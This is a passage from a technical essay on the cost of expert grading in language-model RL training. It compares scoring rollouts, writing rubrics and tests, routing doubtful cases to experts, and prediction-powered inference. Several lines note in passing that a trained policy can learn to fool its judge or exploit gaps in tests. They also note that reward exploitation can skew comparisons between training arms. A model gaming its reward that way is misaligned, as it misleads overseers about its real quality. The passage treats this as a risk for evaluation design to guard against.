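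Other raters are far cheaper than experts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) paid trained annotators between \$0.10 and \$0.70 per preference, each of which took between ten seconds and five minutes. For *JudgeLM* (2023), 100,000 judgements by GPT-4 cost about \$4,000, or 4 cents each. Model prices have changed since then, but at that rate the price of one expert grading would buy 875 judgements.

Reviewing outputs one at a time costs \$35 for a gain of 0.35, so it pays only if a good output is worth more than \$100. That might be true of a legal contract but not of an ordinary chatbot answer.

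### How training changes the sum

Training can spread the cost of a judgement over every output the model later produces. Suppose 3,000 gradings cost \$105,000 and raise the share of good outputs from 50% to 55%. Turning a bad output into a good one is worth 2 on the scale above, so the average output gains 0.10. If a good output is worth 10 cents, that gain is worth 1 cent per output, and the gradings pay for themselves after 10.5 million outputs. A popular assistant would produce that many, but a specialist tool for a few hospitals might not.

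Critiques are also reused within a training run. In their smallest fine-tuning run, Ye and Benton bought 1,500 new critiques every 500 steps. R1-Zero produced 512 rollouts per step, or 256,000 in 500 steps. If a run combined these two rates, each critique would serve about 170 rollouts, and expert feedback would cost about 20 cents per rollout instead of \$35.

However, judgements lose relevance as the policy changes. In Ye and Benton's runs, the proxy agreed less with the expert as training went on. After 350 steps, adding fresh feedback to the proxy's prompt generally didn't restore agreement to its starting level, so feedback bought later may help less than the first batch. If a judgement's usefulness halves every 200 steps, its total benefit over a run of any length is at most that of about 290 steps at full usefulness.

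Expert grades also become outdated as new models are released, whereas a test suite or answer key can grade a new model the day it comes out. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts evaluated models on decisions that European executives face, acknowledges that newer models can't feasibly be added without repeating the whole study, because the organization loses access to the original experts.

### Four ways to spend \$35,000

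At \$105 an hour, \$35,000 buys about 333 hours of expert time. The table uses assumed times of 20 minutes for a review and an hour for writing a rubric or the tests for one task.

| Use of the time | What it buys | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Score rollouts | 1,000 scores, about two training steps at R1-Zero's pace | Almost at once, unless the scores also train a reward model |
| Write rubrics | Criteria for 333 prompts, which a judge can apply to every rollout | When all rollouts meet the criteria, or the policy learns to fool the judge |
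| Write tests and answer keys | Checks for 333 tasks, which a program can run at almost no cost | When the policy always passes, or learns to exploit a gap |
| Review only cases where checker and judge disagree | 1,000 reviews, covering about 3,400 outputs if the two disagree on 29% | As the policy's outputs change |

Scoring rollouts directly is the worst of the four options for training. Scoring all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's rollouts would cost about \$186 million. When the expert can say exactly what is wrong, tests and answer keys are usually the best thing to buy first, because they last and need no judge. Rubrics are for qualities that an expert can describe but a program can't test.

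A rubric costs far less per question when it applies to many questions. Vanguard's 100 graded pairs would have cost \$3,500 at \$35 each, and they produced one rubric for 79,000 training questions. HealthBench has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations, which would cost \$525,000 at an hour per rubric.

Experts can put their judgement into a program without writing it themselves. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) has a language model write programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Giving the model 16 human labels per topic raised the programs' agreement with human assessors by 0.096 to 0.166, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The labels also removed most of the programs' bias toward high grades, probably because they showed where the assessors drew the lines between grades, which the written guidelines had left open.

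More than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade, so each of those four added at least three times as much, on average, as each of the other twelve. The choice of passages mattered more than the number of labels. Labeling the top three results of a keyword search raised agreement by no more than 0.031. An expert with limited time should probably label one example of each grade on several topics before adding more to any of them. However, the study was about grading search results, and nobody trained a policy on the programs.

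Because returns diminish, it is often best to split the budget between tests and rubrics. Suppose the first \$10,000 spent on tests raises the acceptance rate by 4 points and the next \$10,000 by only 1, while each of the first two \$10,000 spent on rubrics raises it by 2. With \$30,000, the trainer should spend \$10,000 on tests and \$20,000 on rubrics. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) applies the same rule to judges. Its method adds the judge with the largest gain for its cost, recalculates the gains of the rest because judges often share mistakes, and stops when none clears a threshold.

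Nobody knows these gains in advance, so it makes sense to run the training-free test first. For each of 80 prompts, one panel reads four outputs and another grades two picks. Those 480 readings would cost \$16,800 at \$35 each, and the results could show that a \$273,000 training comparison isn't worth running.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to experts

Having experts review only the passing outputs that a judge rejects saves money if those are the outputs whose quality is most uncertain. Suppose 80% of passing outputs are good, and the judge and an expert are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors. The judge accepts 71 of every 100 passing outputs, and 96% of those are good, so the expert's opinion wouldn't change the decision to accept them. Of the 29 that the judge rejects, 41% are good, and each review is worth 0.26 extra correct decisions on average. Reviewing all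 100 would add only 0.08 per review.

Under this plan, experts would never see the three bad outputs in every 100 that both the checker and the judge accept, and training could make such outputs more common. Every output should therefore have some chance of expert review. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) calculates a review probability for each comparison, given the budget, and then uses these probabilities to select at random which comparisons to send to people.

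Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report large savings from targeted review of preference data:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
3. It reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the machine labels that look reliable. The method then returns to step 2.

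On a dataset of conversations, human labels for a selected 6% of the pairs raised accuracy in predicting human preferences from 74.7% to 89.6%. Each of those labels raised accuracy about 16 times as much as a label for a randomly chosen pair. On a dataset of summaries, the ratio was about five to one. Policies trained on the resulting conversation data beat a baseline model in 58.1% of comparisons, against 55.7% for policies trained with human labels for every pair and 52.5% when the pairs for human labeling were chosen at random. A language model judged those comparisons, and the human labels were ordinary preferences, not expert ones.

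Ye and Benton found no such benefit. They compared random selection with choosing the outputs on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, or on which its advantages differed most from the expert's. Neither alternative improved the proxy's agreement with the expert, at the start of training or later. Two prompts written from the same samples differed more than the selection methods did. Choosing by disagreement with the expert also required the expert to score every candidate first, so it could reduce the number of critiques but not the number of scores. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* rules out such methods for new cases, because a routing rule can use only what is known before the expensive call, such as a disagreement between two cheap judges.

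The two results are compatible because Ye and Benton put only five or ten selected samples into a prompt, while Xu and colleagues retrained a reward model on a large dataset. Selection alone wasn't enough in Xu and colleagues' study either. When they counted each human label only once and kept doubtful machine labels, five rounds raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A trainer who sends hard cases to experts but then mixes their few verdicts with many unreliable labels may get almost nothing for the money.

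Savings in expert labels also depend on how well a model's uncertainty predicts its errors. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) has experts label the items on which a model is least certain. This saved about 14% of the expert labels with a GPT model and 8% with Claude. Letting the method choose between the two models for each item raised the saving to 42%.

### Combining a few expert grades with many automatic ones

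Experts also have to measure how good the policy is. A judge can reduce the number of gradings this takes, through a method called prediction-powered inference (PPI). The judge grades a large sample of $N$ outputs, and both the judge and the experts grade a small random sample of $n$ others. The estimated acceptance rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(E_j - M_j)$$

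where $M$ is the judge's verdict and $E$ is the expert's, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 outputs. On 200 others it accepts 72% and the experts accept 60%, so it is too lenient by 12 points, and the corrected estimate is 58%.

If the judge and the experts disagree on 20% of the 200 cases, the estimate is about as precise as one from 250 expert gradings without a judge. A refinement called PPI++, which adjusts how much weight the judge gets, would raise that to about 300. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume earlier results don't influence which cases people grade. A trainer who chooses each new case based on earlier results needs a version designed for that.

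Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert gradings by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when the best models judged much weaker ones. The limit therefore applies once a policy becomes as accurate as its judge during training.

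How often to pay for an expert depends on prices as well as accuracy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of outputs to send to the expensive rater when the judge grades all of them:

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_M}{c_E}\cdot\frac{D}{\mathrm{Var}(E) - D}}$$

Here $c_M$ and $c_E$ are the prices of a judge's and an expert's grade. For yes-or-no grades, $D$ is the share of outputs on which the two disagree, and $\mathrm{Var}(E)$ is 0.25 if experts accept half. With a 4-cent judge, a \$35 expert and 15% disagreement, experts should grade about 4% of the outputs. This gives the same precision as experts alone for 37% less. Even a free judge would save only 40%, so making the judge more accurate can save much more than making it cheaper. If the two disagree on a quarter of the outputs or more, the formula no longer applies and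 the trainer should use only experts.

Angelopoulos and colleagues needed only about 40% of the usual budget to reach a given precision in a test on chatbot comparisons, but both raters were language models. In a test with human labels, selecting the cases where the judge was uncertain did little better than random selection at the best rate. Random selection is also simpler and doesn't depend on the judge's estimate of its own uncertainty.

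Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, are more pessimistic. They had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, for 56 pairs in all, and used expert labels only to estimate each judge's error rates. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels than a direct audit, in which people grade a random sample of answers. A judge could be accurate and still not save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. Most of GPT-5.5's answers are correct, so a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything, but such a judge is little help in counting the errors.

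For each of the six useful pairs, the judge saved money once a human label cost more than a certain threshold. These thresholds ranged from \$0.09 to \$21.55, all below the \$35 cost of an expert grading. In the other 50 pairs, no label price would make the judge worthwhile under this method. This is partly because the method relies entirely on the corrected judge, whereas PPI++ can give a poor judge little weight and rely mostly on the expert grades.

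Using PPI to compare training arms requires experts to grade a fresh random sample of outputs from every arm. A judge that supplied the reward in one arm may greatly overrate that arm's outputs while scoring the others accurately. In that case, applying a single correction to all arms would favor the policy that had learned to exploit the judge's errors.
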